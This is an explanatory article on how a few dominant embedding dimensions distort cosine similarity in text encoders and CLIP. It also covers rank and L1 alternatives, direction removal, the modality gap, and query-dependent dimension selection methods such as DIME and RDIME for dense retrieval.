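Across all nineteen encoders, the variance share correlates strongly with the gain, with a rank correlation of 0.86 and a linear correlation of 0.95. The linear correlation falls to 0.91 without GPT-2, whose share is almost three times the next highest and whose gain of 0.148 is unusually large. Several encoders are closely related, so the nineteen results aren't independent, but averaging within the eleven model families still gives a rank correlation of 0.91.

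Model size doesn't explain the split. Qwen2.5-7B gained 0.067 and SFR-Embedding-Mistral only 0.004, although both have about 7 billion parameters. The way an encoder combines tokens doesn't explain it either, since gains among the encoders that average them range from −0.001 to 0.148. Scaling every embedding to length one barely changed the average gain.

Alternatives may simply help wherever cosine does badly, and this explanation is harder to rule out. The gain correlates at −0.75 with cosine's own score. After controlling for that score, variance share and gain still correlate at 0.93, which favors concentration as the explanation. But Parupudi notes that only one encoder in the set has well-spread variance and still does poorly with cosine, so the data can't fully separate the two explanations.

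### How ranks and absolute differences limit a huge coordinate

Rank correlation replaces each coordinate with its position in the sorted vector, so the largest of 768 coordinates gets rank 768 however much larger it is than the next one.

The other four winning formulas use absolute differences (the L1 approach) or something similar. Manhattan distance adds up |u_i − v_i| over all dimensions. Cosine similarity depends on squared differences, which for vectors of length one add up to 2 − 2 cos(u, v). A difference ten times as large therefore counts ten times as much in Manhattan distance and a hundred times as much in cosine similarity. Canberra distance divides each absolute difference by |u_i| + |v_i|, so no dimension can add more than 1.

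For example, suppose vector Q has nine coordinates. The first is 4, and the other eight are four 1s and four −1s in some order. Vector A has the same first coordinate as Q but the opposite sign on the other eight. Vector B matches Q on those eight but has −4 as its first coordinate. If the large coordinate reflects something irrelevant, such as punctuation, B is the better match for Q. The table compares A and B with Q when the large coordinate has size 4 and when it has size 100. For the two distances, lower means more similar.

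| Formula | A, size 4 | B, size 4 | A, size 100 | B, size 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.33 | −0.33 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Rank correlation | −0.28 | 0.28 | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| Manhattan distance | 16 | 8 | 16 | 200 |
| Canberra distance | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

A is more similar under cosine in both cases, while B is more similar under rank correlation and Canberra distance. Under Manhattan distance, B is closer only when the large coordinate is smaller than 8. Under a fractional distance, which adds up the square roots of the absolute differences, B is closer until that coordinate reaches 64.

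The gains on concentrated encoders follow the same order: 0.028 for Manhattan distance, 0.034 for the fractional distance, 0.051 for Canberra distance and 0.053 for rank correlation. The fifth measure that improved, Bray–Curtis similarity, is a rescaled variant of Manhattan distance and gained 0.039. Chebyshev distance lost 0.115 because it keeps only the single largest difference, which increases the influence of a huge coordinate.

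*Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity* (Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues, 2019) had already applied the argument for ranks to word vectors. GloVe vectors contain a few very large coordinates, and switching from cosine to rank correlation raised their agreement with human ratings on SimLex-999 from 40.8 to 46.0. Word2Vec vectors have few such outliers, and the switch lowered their agreement slightly, from 44.2 to 43.9.

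Zhelezniak, Shen and colleagues (2019) tested the mechanism more directly in a follow-up, *Correlations between Word Vector Sets*. They combined word vectors into sentence vectors and clipped the highest and lowest 5% of each vector's values. Ordinary correlation then did almost as well as rank correlation, so the benefit of ranks came almost entirely from reducing the effect of outliers.

Parupudi also supports L1 distances with an older result about a different effect. Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim, in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space* (2001), showed that for evenly distributed random points, the gap between the nearest and farthest neighbors is relatively larger under Manhattan than under Euclidean distance. Their proof doesn't need any coordinate to be unusually large. If this effect explained why Manhattan distance wins, Manhattan distance should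 also help on well-spread encoders, but it lost 0.001 there. Mirkes, Allohibi and Gorban, in *Fractional Norms and Quasinorms Do Not Help to Overcome the Curse of Dimensionality* (2020), also found that the extra contrast of fractional distances fades as the number of dimensions grows.

Unlike cosine, rank and L1 formulas depend on the choice of axes. If a rotation spread a dominant direction over hundreds of coordinates, these formulas would have no single outlier to limit. Their success is therefore indirect evidence that much of the excess variance in these language models lies along a few of the stored axes.

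### Removing the dominant directions

Parupudi tested whether concentration causes the problem by removing the directions of greatest variance, as in the all-but-the-top repair. These directions are computed from the data, so rotating the axes doesn't change the cosines after removal. If the dominant directions make cosine similarity less accurate, removing them should improve it, and the other formulas should then perform little better.

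On the nine concentrated encoders, removing one direction raised cosine's average Spearman correlation from 0.324 to 0.364 and cut the best alternative's advantage over cosine by 38%. Removing five directions cut that advantage by 76%. Removing ten cut it by 87% and raised cosine's correlation to 0.417, compared with about 0.379 from changing the formula without changing the embeddings.

To test whether deleting any ten directions would have helped, Parupudi removed ten random perpendicular directions instead, averaging over five draws per encoder. The advantage fell by only 10%, from 0.055 to 0.049. For GPT-2, removing the top ten directions cut the advantage from 0.148 to 0.016, but it was 0.21 after removing ten random ones.

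The control rules out the number of deleted directions as the cause, but not other differences between the two sets of directions. Ten random directions out of 768 hold about 1.3% of the variance on average, so deleting them removes very little. The top ten may also encode sentence length, topic or word frequency, which would be deleted too. Parupudi therefore does not call the test a clean causal proof.

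On the well-spread encoders, the same removal lowered cosine's score by 0.014 on average. Their leading directions carry information about meaning, so routinely deleting large directions would do harm. It makes sense to calculate the variance share first. If it is high, the user can remove a few directions or standardize, as Timkey and van Schijndel did, or switch to rank correlation. Parupudi did not compare these formulas with standardization.

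### High average similarity, training and concentration

Of the nineteen encoders, GPT-2 has the largest share of variance in a single coordinate (41%) and the highest average cosine between random sentences (0.996). Parupudi argues that when one direction dominates, nearly every pair of sentences looks alike, so cosine can't be used to tell them apart.

These are separate problems, however. An average of 0.996 leaves only 0.4% of the squared length of the unit-length embeddings to vary between sentences. Like a constant dimension, this need not change the ranking by itself. The ranking gets worse when most of the remaining variation lies in one irrelevant dimension.

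E5-large shows that a high average cosine can be harmless. Random pairs average 0.70, higher than with Qwen2.5-7B, but the top dimension accounts for only 0.2% of the variance, and replacing cosine with other formulas doesn't help. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) reports the same for the related e5-base. That encoder gave 82.6% of the STS-B test pairs a cosine of at least 0.8, although people rated only 24.5% of them that similar. Its Spearman correlation with the ratings was still 0.864, the highest of six encoders.

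Any fixed cosine threshold is unreliable for e5-base. Of the pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8, only 29.6% were similar according to the human ratings. Tacheny fitted an increasing curve that converts each encoder's cosines to the human scale. With the threshold set at 0.8 on the converted scores, the figure rose to between 83% and 86%, depending on the type of curve, and the order of the pairs barely changed. No such curve could fix GPT-2's cosines, because their problem is the order of the pairs.

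Contrastive training usually produces well-spread embeddings. Nine of the ten contrastively trained encoders are well spread, while eight of the nine plain language models are concentrated. For the two exceptions, geometry rather than training method predicts whether the alternatives to cosine similarity help. They help E5-Mistral, which is concentrated despite contrastive training, but not multilingual BERT, which is well spread without it.

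Two encoders are weak evidence, especially since both are fairly near the cut-off. Other measures of spread would also sort the encoders differently. The participation ratio, as a fraction of all dimensions, is 0.069 for multilingual BERT and 0.065 for BERT, which Parupudi places in the concentrated group. It is only 0.028 for SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which is in the well-spread group.

E5-Mistral's geometry also depends on the instruction it is given. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) embedded 10,000 Wikipedia texts with different instructions and computed IsoScore, which measures how evenly the embeddings are spread, from 0 (very uneven) to 1 (perfectly even). E5-Mistral scored about 0.006 with classification instructions and 0.076 with search-query instructions. The variance share should therefore be measured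 on the same kind of text and instruction that the encoder will be used with.

### Outlier tokens in vision encoders

A similar effect occurs in individual tokens of vision encoders, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In the middle layers, a few tokens, typically from uninformative background patches, develop very large coordinates.

In *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers*, Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2025) compared outlier tokens across 64 images in the vision encoder SigLIP. Outlier tokens from different images had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, against 0.26 for ordinary tokens. Shared content is unlikely to explain this, because the images were a random sample.

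The outlier tokens look alike because their large entries fall on the same dimensions, which engineers call channels. Take two perpendicular vectors of length L and add a large value C to one coordinate of each, where both were zero. If it is the same coordinate, the cosine becomes

C² / (L² + C²)

which is 0.9 when C is three times L and approaches 1 as C grows. If the value goes into a different coordinate in each vector, the cosine stays at zero. Kim and colleagues prove the general version, in which the cosine of any two vectors tends to 1 in the first case and to 0 in the second. Large coordinates alone are thus not enough to make tokens similar.

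The same few neurons seem to cause the outliers. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reports that in OpenCLIP, another vision encoder, fewer than ten neurons in one layer were consistently very active at outlier patches across 1,000 images.

Outlier tokens from different images are similar enough to be reused, so a high cosine between two of them is weak evidence of what either patch depicts. Kim and colleagues averaged stored data from outlier tokens in reference images, gave SigLIP the average as it processed new images, and deleted the outliers that still arose. The largest coordinate fell from about 36 to 4. The accuracy of a version that stores numbers in 8 bits rose from 69.7% to 74.4%, close to the full-precision model's 76.1%.

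## CLIP: the few dimensions that separate images from text

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, matches images with text, using a separate encoder for each. Both encoders produce embeddings with the same number of dimensions (512 in the smaller versions), so a program can compute the cosine similarity between a photograph and a sentence. To classify a photograph, the program can embed phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a frog" and pick the one whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's.

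A few of CLIP's dimensions separate images from texts almost completely. These dimensions can contribute almost nothing to cosine similarity, because each contribution is the product of two coordinates and is close to zero whenever either coordinate is. Finding them therefore requires a different decomposition of the same score.

### Matched pairs that stay apart

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images with captions. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. For one image, the loss that training tries to reduce is

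loss = −log( exp(s/τ) / (exp(s_1/τ) + … + exp(s_N/τ)) )

Here s is the image's cosine with its own caption, and s_1 to s_N are its cosines with all N captions in the batch. The temperature τ, which CLIP also learns, ends up at 0.01. At that value, a wrong caption whose cosine is 0.05 lower than the right caption's adds less than 1% as much to the sum as the right caption does. Training also applies the formula to each caption against all the images and averages the results.

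CLIP's loss is low when the right caption has a higher cosine with the image than the other captions do, even if that cosine is low. Subtracting 0.3 from every cosine in the batch would not change the loss, because the same factor cancels from the numerator and denominator of the softmax.

*Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy completely separate regions, so even an image and its caption are not close together. The paper called this separation the modality gap (a modality is a type of data). All the embeddings lie on a sphere of radius one, and for 5,000 captioned photographs from the COCO dataset, the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding were 0.82 apart. Cosines between images and texts are correspondingly low. In *When Text and Images Don't Mix* (2024), the cosines between small photographs and their correct class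 labels peak at around 0.25.

### Two coordinates are enough to tell them apart

In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether all dimensions contribute to the gap between images and text. They compared each dimension's mean over the COCO images with its mean over the captions. Most dimensions had very similar means, but a few differed greatly, and two of those were enough to separate images from texts perfectly. These dimensions varied a lot within one modality and hardly at all within the other.

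Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, found the same pattern in another version of CLIP, using embeddings before scaling to length one. For each dimension, they divided the difference between the image mean and the text mean by the combined spread of the two groups. Nine of the 512 dimensions stood out. A linear classifier given only dimensions 93 and 134 correctly classified every COCO item as image or text.

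Schrodi and colleagues compared each dimension's average over images with its average over texts. The difference does not measure how much the dimension contributes to cosine similarity, which depends on the product of an image's coordinate and a caption's. The dominant dimensions of BERT and XLNet give large products because nearly all tokens have large values there. A dimension that is large for images and near zero for texts gives a product near zero, so it adds little to the similarity between an image and a caption.

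### From products to squared differences

The identity mentioned earlier in connection with Manhattan distance links the two views. Written out for vectors u and v of length one, it is

(u_1 − v_1)² + … + (u_d − v_d)² = |u|² + |v|² − 2 u·v = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

Dimension i contributes u_i² + v_i² − 2u_i v_i to this total. The two squares are the dimension's contributions to the vectors' squared lengths, and the last term is −2 times its product, u_i v_i.

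Suppose images average 0.5 on one dimension and texts average 0. For a typical image and text, the product on that dimension is zero, so it seems irrelevant. But it takes up 0.25 of the image's squared length, which leaves the other coordinates with a length of √0.75 ≈ 0.87. The cosine therefore can't exceed 0.87, even if those coordinates point in the same direction as the text's. At that maximum, the total squared difference is 0.27, and this dimension supplies 0.25 of it. If texts also have 0.5 on a second dimension where images have zero, the maximum cosine falls to 0.75, although the products on both dimensions are zero.

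Real cosines of about 0.25 are far below either cap, so the gap between the means only partly explains why they are low. A cosine of 0.25 corresponds to a squared distance of 1.5, and the squared distance between the means is less than half of that, at 0.82², or 0.67. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different datasets. The rest of the squared distance reflects how individual images differ from their own texts after the means are subtracted.

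A dimension like this doesn't necessarily change any ranking. If every candidate text has a coordinate of zero in that dimension, the image's value of 0.5 multiplies all its cosines by 0.87, so their order stays the same.

The dimensions that separate images from text can affect rankings when a few images have unusual values in them. In *ANSEL Photobot*, Rivkin, Dudek and colleagues (2023) built a robot photographer that used CLIP to pick the video frames closest to phrases such as "A photo of the birthday cake". All their text embeddings had very large values in dimensions 316 and 440, where most frames had small ones. One extremely poor frame had the largest values in both dimensions, and the resulting products raised its score for every phrase. The team made such frames less dominant by setting every coordinate with a magnitude above 0.3 to zero and rescaling the embeddings to length one.

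*Not All Features Matter* (2023) chooses dimensions for classification by averaging each dimension's product over pairs of different classes. It favors dimensions with a low average and values that vary widely across classes. For one version of CLIP, this kept 500 of 1,024 dimensions.

### Removing the separating dimensions

In one experiment, removing the dimensions that separate images from texts closed the gap between them but did not improve caption retrieval. Schrodi and colleagues set the dimensions to zero one after another, starting with the one whose mean differed most between images and texts, and rescaled the embeddings each time. The gap closed gradually. Accuracy at finding an image's caption fell sharply, then partly recovered as they removed more dimensions, but it stayed below its original level.

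They attribute the drop to changed neighborhoods, meaning that different texts become an image's nearest ones. Their illustration uses an image (8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.3), its own caption (5, 0.13, 0.035, 0.02) and a wrong caption (5, 1.5, 0.7, 0.45). The cosines are:

| Dimensions kept | Own caption | Wrong caption |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.995 | 0.975 |
| Last three | 0.822 | 0.917 |
| Last two | 0.993 | 0.986 |

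With all four dimensions, the first contributes 0.992 to the right caption's cosine and 0.939 to the wrong one's. That difference alone puts the right caption ahead, and deleting the first dimension reverses the order. Deleting the second dimension as well restores it, which mimics the drop and recovery.

In this example, though, the image and both captions are large on the same dimension, unlike the case where only one modality is large. The order can also flip when the deleted products are zero. Suppose an image has a coordinate of zero on a dimension where caption A has 0.5 and caption B has 0.7. If the image's cosine is 0.30 with A and 0.28 with B, A ranks higher. Deleting the dimension shortens A to length 0.87 and B to length 0.71, so after rescaling the cosines are 0.35 and 0.39, and B ranks higher. Such flips are possible because these coordinates vary widely within one modality.

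Shifting one modality toward the other has not reliably helped either. Schrodi and colleagues suggest that images and texts have different neighborhoods to begin with. They averaged the embeddings of each class, ranked every class's nearest neighbors among images and among texts, and measured the share of neighbor pairs whose order differed between the two rankings. The share was 34% for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and about 50% for sets of 100 classes. Two unrelated rankings would differ in 50% of pairs on average, so this is a very large disagreement for a model that classifies images well.

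How much the deletion closes the gap depends on the measure. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) repeated the deletion in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* and found that the distance between the means fell from 0.72 to 0.22, but a linear classifier could still separate every image from every text. The few dimensions are sufficient to separate the modalities but not necessary, because small differences in the other dimensions add up.

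Subtracting each modality's own mean worked better by that test. The distance fell to zero, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. Subtraction also didn't hurt retrieval. In embeddings reconstructed by a second network, the share of queries whose true match ranked first rose from 88.2% to 89.8%. Subtraction removes the constant difference between modalities but keeps the variation within each one, whereas zeroing a coordinate deletes both. The result therefore supports the view that zeroing lowered accuracy by removing that variation rather than by narrowing the gap.

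Even after subtraction, the two sets of embeddings had different shapes. Dhimoïla and colleagues matched them more closely by writing each embedding as a combination of a few learned features and deleting the features that activate only for images or only for text. Retrieval stayed at 96.4% in the larger OpenCLIP model but fell from 88.2% to 76.0% in the smallest CLIP model, although they describe the deletion as harmless.

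### Competing explanations for the gap

Liang and colleagues argue that the gap between image and text embeddings exists before training and that training preserves it. A network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In a randomly initialized ResNet, a common image network, the average cosine similarity between two images was 0.99. Different random weights produce different cones, so the embeddings from CLIP's two encoders start far apart. When the researchers moved CLIP's trained image and text embeddings closer together, the loss increased at CLIP's low temperature.

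A gap can also appear when the two sets of embeddings overlap at the start of training, so initial separation can't fully explain it. In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder, shifted one encoder's embeddings so that the two sets initially overlapped, and trained the encoders on pairs of identical images. After they trained on 2,048 images until the loss reached zero, the means were only 0.06 apart, but a linear classifier separated the two encoders' outputs perfectly. They conclude that the contrastive loss itself creates the separation, and propose calling it the "contrastive gap".

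Schrodi and colleagues attribute the separation between images and text mostly to the data. An image contains far more than its caption mentions, and the image encoder can't predict which details the caption will include. This information imbalance limits how closely an image can match its caption. They argue that training then reduces the loss mainly by pushing mismatched pairs apart, and because the loss only compares images with texts, this drives the modalities apart.

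A test of this idea used images of handwritten digits that varied in five attributes, such as color and thickness, and changed how many of those attributes the captions named. The more attributes the captions named, the smaller the gap became. With complete captions, training closed even a large initial gap, which is evidence against the view that training only preserves the gap. On real photographs, models trained on whole captions had smaller gaps than models trained on halves or quarters of the same captions.

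They also repeated the experiment with identical images, starting both encoders from the same weights. The means were 0.058 apart after training, much as Fahim and colleagues had found. When they randomly cropped the second image half of the time, so that it showed less than the first, the distance rose to 0.265. The two results are compatible because two separate encoders can become distinguishable without any imbalance, though imbalance accounts for much more of the distance.

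However, pushing the modalities apart does not by itself lower the loss, because an equal drop in every cosine cancels out. A further explanation from Schrodi and colleagues avoids this problem. They propose that the gap lets the model express uncertainty. In the worked example, a value of 0.5 on an image's separating dimension shrinks all its cosines by the same factor, which also shrinks the differences between captions and makes the probabilities less confident. This coordinate can vary from image to image, so the model can adjust its confidence for each one, whereas temperature can only adjust confidence for all images at once.

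To test this account, they took a model trained on whole captions and continued training it on quarter captions, which leave more uncertainty. The gap grew considerably more when the temperature was frozen than when it could change, but the predictions ended up similarly uncertain. This is expected if the gap substitutes for temperature, although they do not claim that the gap itself causes the change.

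In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) started two image encoders from identical weights, and at low temperature their embeddings separated almost immediately. Each encoder received its own rotated, cropped and noisy version of a digit, so here too the pairs shared only part of their information. Adding mismatched pairs from within each modality to the contrastive loss reduced the gap.

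*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) explains how an initial gap could persist through training. It proves that if the two modalities start as tight, distant clusters, training first removes each cluster's variation along the line between them. Under further assumptions, training then stops moving embeddings along that line and aligns the pairs in all other directions. This leaves a constant offset between the modalities, perpendicular to the variation within each. Removing the offset doesn't change accuracy but makes predictions more stable under small disturbances. CLIP fits this account only loosely, because the coordinates that separate images from text vary a lot within one modality.

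None of these accounts explains why the gap falls on a few stored coordinates. The loss depends only on dot products, so it doesn't favor the stored axes. The concentration probably comes from how the encoders are built or optimized.

### Directions with almost no variance

CLIP also has many directions along which embeddings hardly vary. Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026), in *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, computed one covariance matrix for images and one for texts, averaged the two, and found the principal directions of the result. In CLIP ViT-L/14, a larger version with 768 dimensions, 164 directions had variance below their cut-off.

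Removing all 164 directions lowered top-5 accuracy on ImageNet from 91.2% to 91.1%. Removing 164 random directions lowered it to 89.3% on average. In the largest model tested, SigLIP2 ViT-L/16, removing 405 of 1,024 directions lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, compared with 5.1 points for random ones.

Each of the 164 removed principal directions mixes many stored coordinates, so the finding doesn't mean that 164 stored numbers could be dropped without loss. The random control is also lenient, because it removes much more of the variance. With a cut-off of about 10^−3.6, each removed principal direction holds less than 0.03% of the variance, so all 164 hold at most about 4%, whereas 164 random directions hold about 21% on average.

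These variances ignore each modality's mean, so a direction with a large constant difference between images and texts could still fall below the cut-off. There is little sign of this in CLIP ViT-L/14, where removing the 164 directions raised the average cosine of matching pairs by only 0.0009. Many of the images with the largest components in these directions were placeholders for pictures no longer available online.

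## Document search: keeping only the dimensions a query and its documents share

Deleting dimensions left CLIP's accuracy about the same at best, but it can improve document search results if the choice of dimensions depends on the query.

A dense retrieval system embeds every document in advance with an encoder and stores the embeddings. When someone enters a query, the system embeds it with the same encoder and ranks the documents by the dot product of their embeddings with the query's. The dot product equals cosine similarity if all embeddings have length one.

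An encoder has to serve every possible query with the same dimensions, so some of them may only add noise to a particular search. Faggioli, Ferro and colleagues (2024), in *Dimension Importance Estimation for Dense Information Retrieval*, proposed a way to find the useful ones, which they call DIME. It has four steps:

1. Obtain a document that probably answers the query.
2. Multiply the query's embedding q by that document's embedding p, position by position, to get a product q_i p_i for each dimension.
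3. Keep the dimensions with the largest products and set the query's other coordinates to zero. The pattern of kept and deleted dimensions is called a mask.
4. Search again with the masked query.

DIME sets dimensions to zero only in the query, so the stored document vectors don't change. Each zero removes that dimension from every dot product, and a document's new score is the sum of its products with the query on the kept dimensions. The earlier ablations rescaled both vectors after deleting a dimension, whereas DIME only drops terms from the sum.

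### Two documents change places

Suppose the query vector is (0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1) and the collection contains three documents, P, A and B. P and A answer the query, but B doesn't. All four vectors have length one.

| Document | Embedding | Products with the query | Full score | Score on dimensions 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0.7, 0.7, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.49, 0.35, −0.05, 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
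| B | (0.1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5) | 0.07, 0.25, 0.35, 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| A | (0.7, 0.5, −0.1, −0.5) | 0.49, 0.25, −0.05, −0.05 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

Ordinary search ranks P first, so DIME uses P as the presumed answer. P's largest products with the query are on the first two dimensions. When DIME keeps only those two, A moves above B, because nearly half of B's score came from the third dimension, where P and the query differ.

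DIME depends on choosing a relevant document as the presumed answer. If it had chosen B, it would have kept dimensions 2 and 3, and the irrelevant B would have ranked first with a score of 0.60, ahead of P at 0.30 and A at 0.20. Keeping the dimensions with the largest products gives the presumed answer the highest score that any mask of that size can give it, so DIME biases the ranking toward whatever document it starts from.

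### Where the extra document comes from

Faggioli and colleagues tried several sources for the presumed answer. The simplest is the top result of the ordinary search, or the average of the top few. Another is a passage that GPT-4 writes in reply to the query and the encoder then embeds. The passage doesn't have to be correct, because the user never sees it. They also simulated a user clicking on a relevant result by picking a document that human judges had rated highly.

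They tested three encoders with 768 dimensions, called ANCE, Contriever and TAS-B. Their main measure, nDCG@10, rates the first ten results from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. With Contriever on 43 web search queries from a 2019 benchmark, the scores were:

| How the dimensions were chosen | Extra document | nDCG@10 with 60% of dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (all dimensions) | none | 0.675 |
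| Largest coordinates in the query | none | 0.676 |
| Largest products | top search result | 0.686 |
| Largest products | passage written by GPT-4 | 0.752 |
| Largest products | document rated relevant | 0.771 |

Choosing dimensions by the size of the query's own coordinates never produced a significant gain with any encoder or dataset. Gains appear only when the system has an extra document, and they grow with that document's quality, so the document may account for much of the improvement. A fairer baseline would use the same document without deleting any dimensions, for example by averaging it with the query. Search engines have used this kind of feedback since the 1970s, but Faggioli and colleagues compare their masks only with the unchanged query. When the click is simulated, some of the gain may also come from the clicked document moving up the ranking, unless the scoring excludes it.

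The two explanations are closely connected, as a change of axes shows. If the first axis points along the extra document, only the first product is nonzero. Keeping only that dimension ranks every document by its dot product with the extra document, so on these axes DIME amounts to replacing the query with the extra document.

In *Unveiling DIME*, Campagnano, Mallia and Silvestri (2025) closely reproduced the original gains and found similar ones with four newer encoders. Results were more mixed on 13 search tasks from other fields. With the arctic-v2 encoder, using top results as the extra documents raised the score on NFCorpus, a medical collection, from 0.352 to as much as 0.369. On HotpotQA, however, no setting scored above 0.668, while the full embedding scored 0.682. Each HotpotQA question needs facts from two articles, so a mask built around one article may make the other harder to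 find.

The researchers also replaced GPT-4 with smaller open models. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, worked nearly as well. Versions of DeepSeek R1 did slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to shorter answers with less content to compare. This again suggests that the text of the extra document matters a lot.

### Subtracting irrelevant documents

A dimension can have a large product without separating good results from bad ones. DIME may keep a dimension whose value is large but constant, like those in some language models, and drop a more useful one.

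D'Erasmo, Trappolini and colleagues (2024), in *ECLIPSE*, address this by also using documents that probably don't answer the query. Their score for dimension i is

α q_i s_i − β q_i m_i

Here, s is the presumed answer, m is the average of a few documents from the bottom of the first 1,000 results, and α and β are adjustable weights. With equal weights, a coordinate that all documents share cancels out.

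One of their example queries is "What is an active margin", which asks about a geology term. With ANCE, DIME returned a passage about margin accounts for trading options. ECLIPSE returned passages about continental margins, and average precision, which measures how high the relevant documents rank overall, rose from 0.183 to 0.498.

On the 43 queries from 2019, ECLIPSE with a model-written passage gave ANCE an nDCG@10 of 0.706, compared with 0.663 for DIME. The gain over DIME was much smaller for Contriever (0.745 to 0.751) and TAS-B (0.768 to 0.775). These are the best scores across several fractions of retained dimensions, and ECLIPSE has more settings to adjust than DIME, so part of its advantage may come from tuning.

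Drawing the irrelevant documents at random from the last 150 of the 1,000 results worked about as well as taking the very last ones. Taking them from the bottom of the first 50 results helped less, probably because those documents still had much in common with the relevant ones. So subtracting m may work mainly by removing what most documents share. A simple test would be to subtract the average of the whole collection instead.

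### A threshold from signal and noise

DIME ranks the dimensions but doesn't determine how many to keep. D'Erasmo, Campagnano and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of DIME*, derive a threshold from a simple model of search. They treat the query and a relevant document as two noisy copies of the same signal θ, which represents what the user wants to know:

q_i = θ_i + query noise, p_i = θ_i + document noise

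The noise averages zero, and the query noise has variance ε² on every dimension. If the two kinds of noise are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

E[q_i p_i] = E[q_i] × E[p_i] = θ_i²

So DIME's product estimates the squared signal. Keeping a dimension leaves its noise in the query, which adds an expected squared error of ε², while setting it to zero loses its signal, which adds a squared error of θ_i². The total expected error is smallest when the system keeps exactly the dimensions where θ_i² is greater than ε².

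Neither quantity is known, but both can be estimated. The product stands in for θ_i². Since q_i² averages θ_i² + ε², the mean of q_i² − q_i p_i over all dimensions estimates ε². The resulting method, RDIME, keeps dimension i if

q_i p_i > [(q_1² − q_1 p_1) + … + (q_d² − q_d p_d)] / d

For vectors of length one, the squares sum to 1 and the products sum to the cosine c, so the right-hand side is (1 − c)/d. In the example above, c is 0.80 and d is 4, so the threshold is 0.05. RDIME would keep the products of 0.49 and 0.35 and drop the other two, as before.

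The independence assumption is doubtful when the document comes from the search itself, because the system chose it for resembling the query, including the query's noise. Suppose the query's noise and the document's noise have a positive covariance κ on every dimension. The product then averages θ_i² + κ, and the noise estimate falls to ε² − κ. On average, RDIME keeps a dimension when θ_i² exceeds ε² − 2κ. This threshold is too low, so RDIME keeps too many dimensions.

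An extreme case shows that selection alone can create such a bias. Suppose a query and a million documents are all random vectors, with 768 coordinates drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. By chance, the best match will have a cosine of about 0.18 with the query. The product of its coordinate and the query's coordinate q_i will average about 0.18 q_i² on each dimension, so the dimensions where the query happens to have large values will appear to carry signal even though there is none.

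Real matches usually have much higher cosines, so chance can't explain most of their similarity. However, D'Erasmo and colleagues don't measure how large the bias is in practice. A model-written passage avoids the selection problem because nobody chose it for its embedding, but the same encoder still processes both the query and the passage and may make similar errors on both.

The estimates are also imprecise. Averaging over more documents reduces the document noise, but every product contains the same query noise. D'Erasmo and colleagues calculate that even with unlimited documents and ideal weights, the squared error of the estimate would still be ε²θ_i². For a borderline dimension, where θ_i² equals the threshold ε², the typical error is then also ε².

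### How many dimensions RDIME keeps

Despite these doubts, RDIME works about as well as choosing the best fixed fraction by trial and error. The table shows nDCG@10 with passages written by a language model, on the 2019 web queries and on Robust04, an older collection that differs from the encoders' training data.

| Encoder | Queries | All dimensions | Best of 40%, 60% and 80% | RDIME | Kept by RDIME |
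|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 2019 web | 0.677 | 0.745 | 0.741 | 59% |
| Contriever | Robust04 | 0.480 | 0.527 | 0.524 | 57% |
| TAS-B | 2019 web | 0.719 | 0.763 | 0.766 | 54% |
| TAS-B | Robust04 | 0.428 | 0.469 | 0.472 | 54% |
| ANCE | 2019 web | 0.645 | 0.663 | 0.656 | 94% |
| ANCE | Robust04 | 0.384 | 0.392 | 0.387 | 94% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to RDIME, because finding the best fixed fraction requires the test results, which RDIME doesn't use. Across all its tests, RDIME kept an average of 43% to 63% of the dimensions for Contriever and TAS-B, and 92% to 94% for ANCE. The fraction also varied widely between queries, ranging from 30% to 70% for most queries with Contriever or TAS-B.

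D'Erasmo and colleagues conclude that ANCE spreads its information evenly over the dimensions, while the other two encoders concentrate it in fewer. But the result may have another explanation. RDIME's threshold, (1 − c)/d, falls as the query and the document become more similar, so more dimensions pass it. For the featureless bell-curve vectors described earlier, RDIME would keep about 34% of the dimensions at a cosine of 0.5, 48% at 0.7, 57% at 0.8 and 90% at 0.99.

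Keeping half the dimensions is therefore not evidence that information is concentrated, since RDIME would also keep half of them for vectors with no special structure at a cosine slightly above 0.7. Cosines above 0.99 between ANCE's queries and documents would produce its figure, however ANCE distributed its information. These percentages assume vectors of length one with a mean of zero, so they are only a rough guide for real encoders. Plotting the fraction kept against the cosine for each query would help show whether the results come from concentrated information or from high cosines.

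### Learning which dimensions to keep

If people have already judged which documents are relevant to many queries, a system can learn to choose the dimensions from the query alone. Wu, Zhang and Nie (2026), in *Learning to Select*, trained a small network with one layer to do this. For each training query, they computed a target score for every dimension:

r_i = q_i (p_i − n_i)

Here p is the average of the relevant documents, weighted by relevance, and n is the average of 64 irrelevant documents that the encoder ranked highly. The network learns to predict which dimensions have high target scores. For a new query, it needs no extra document or preliminary search.

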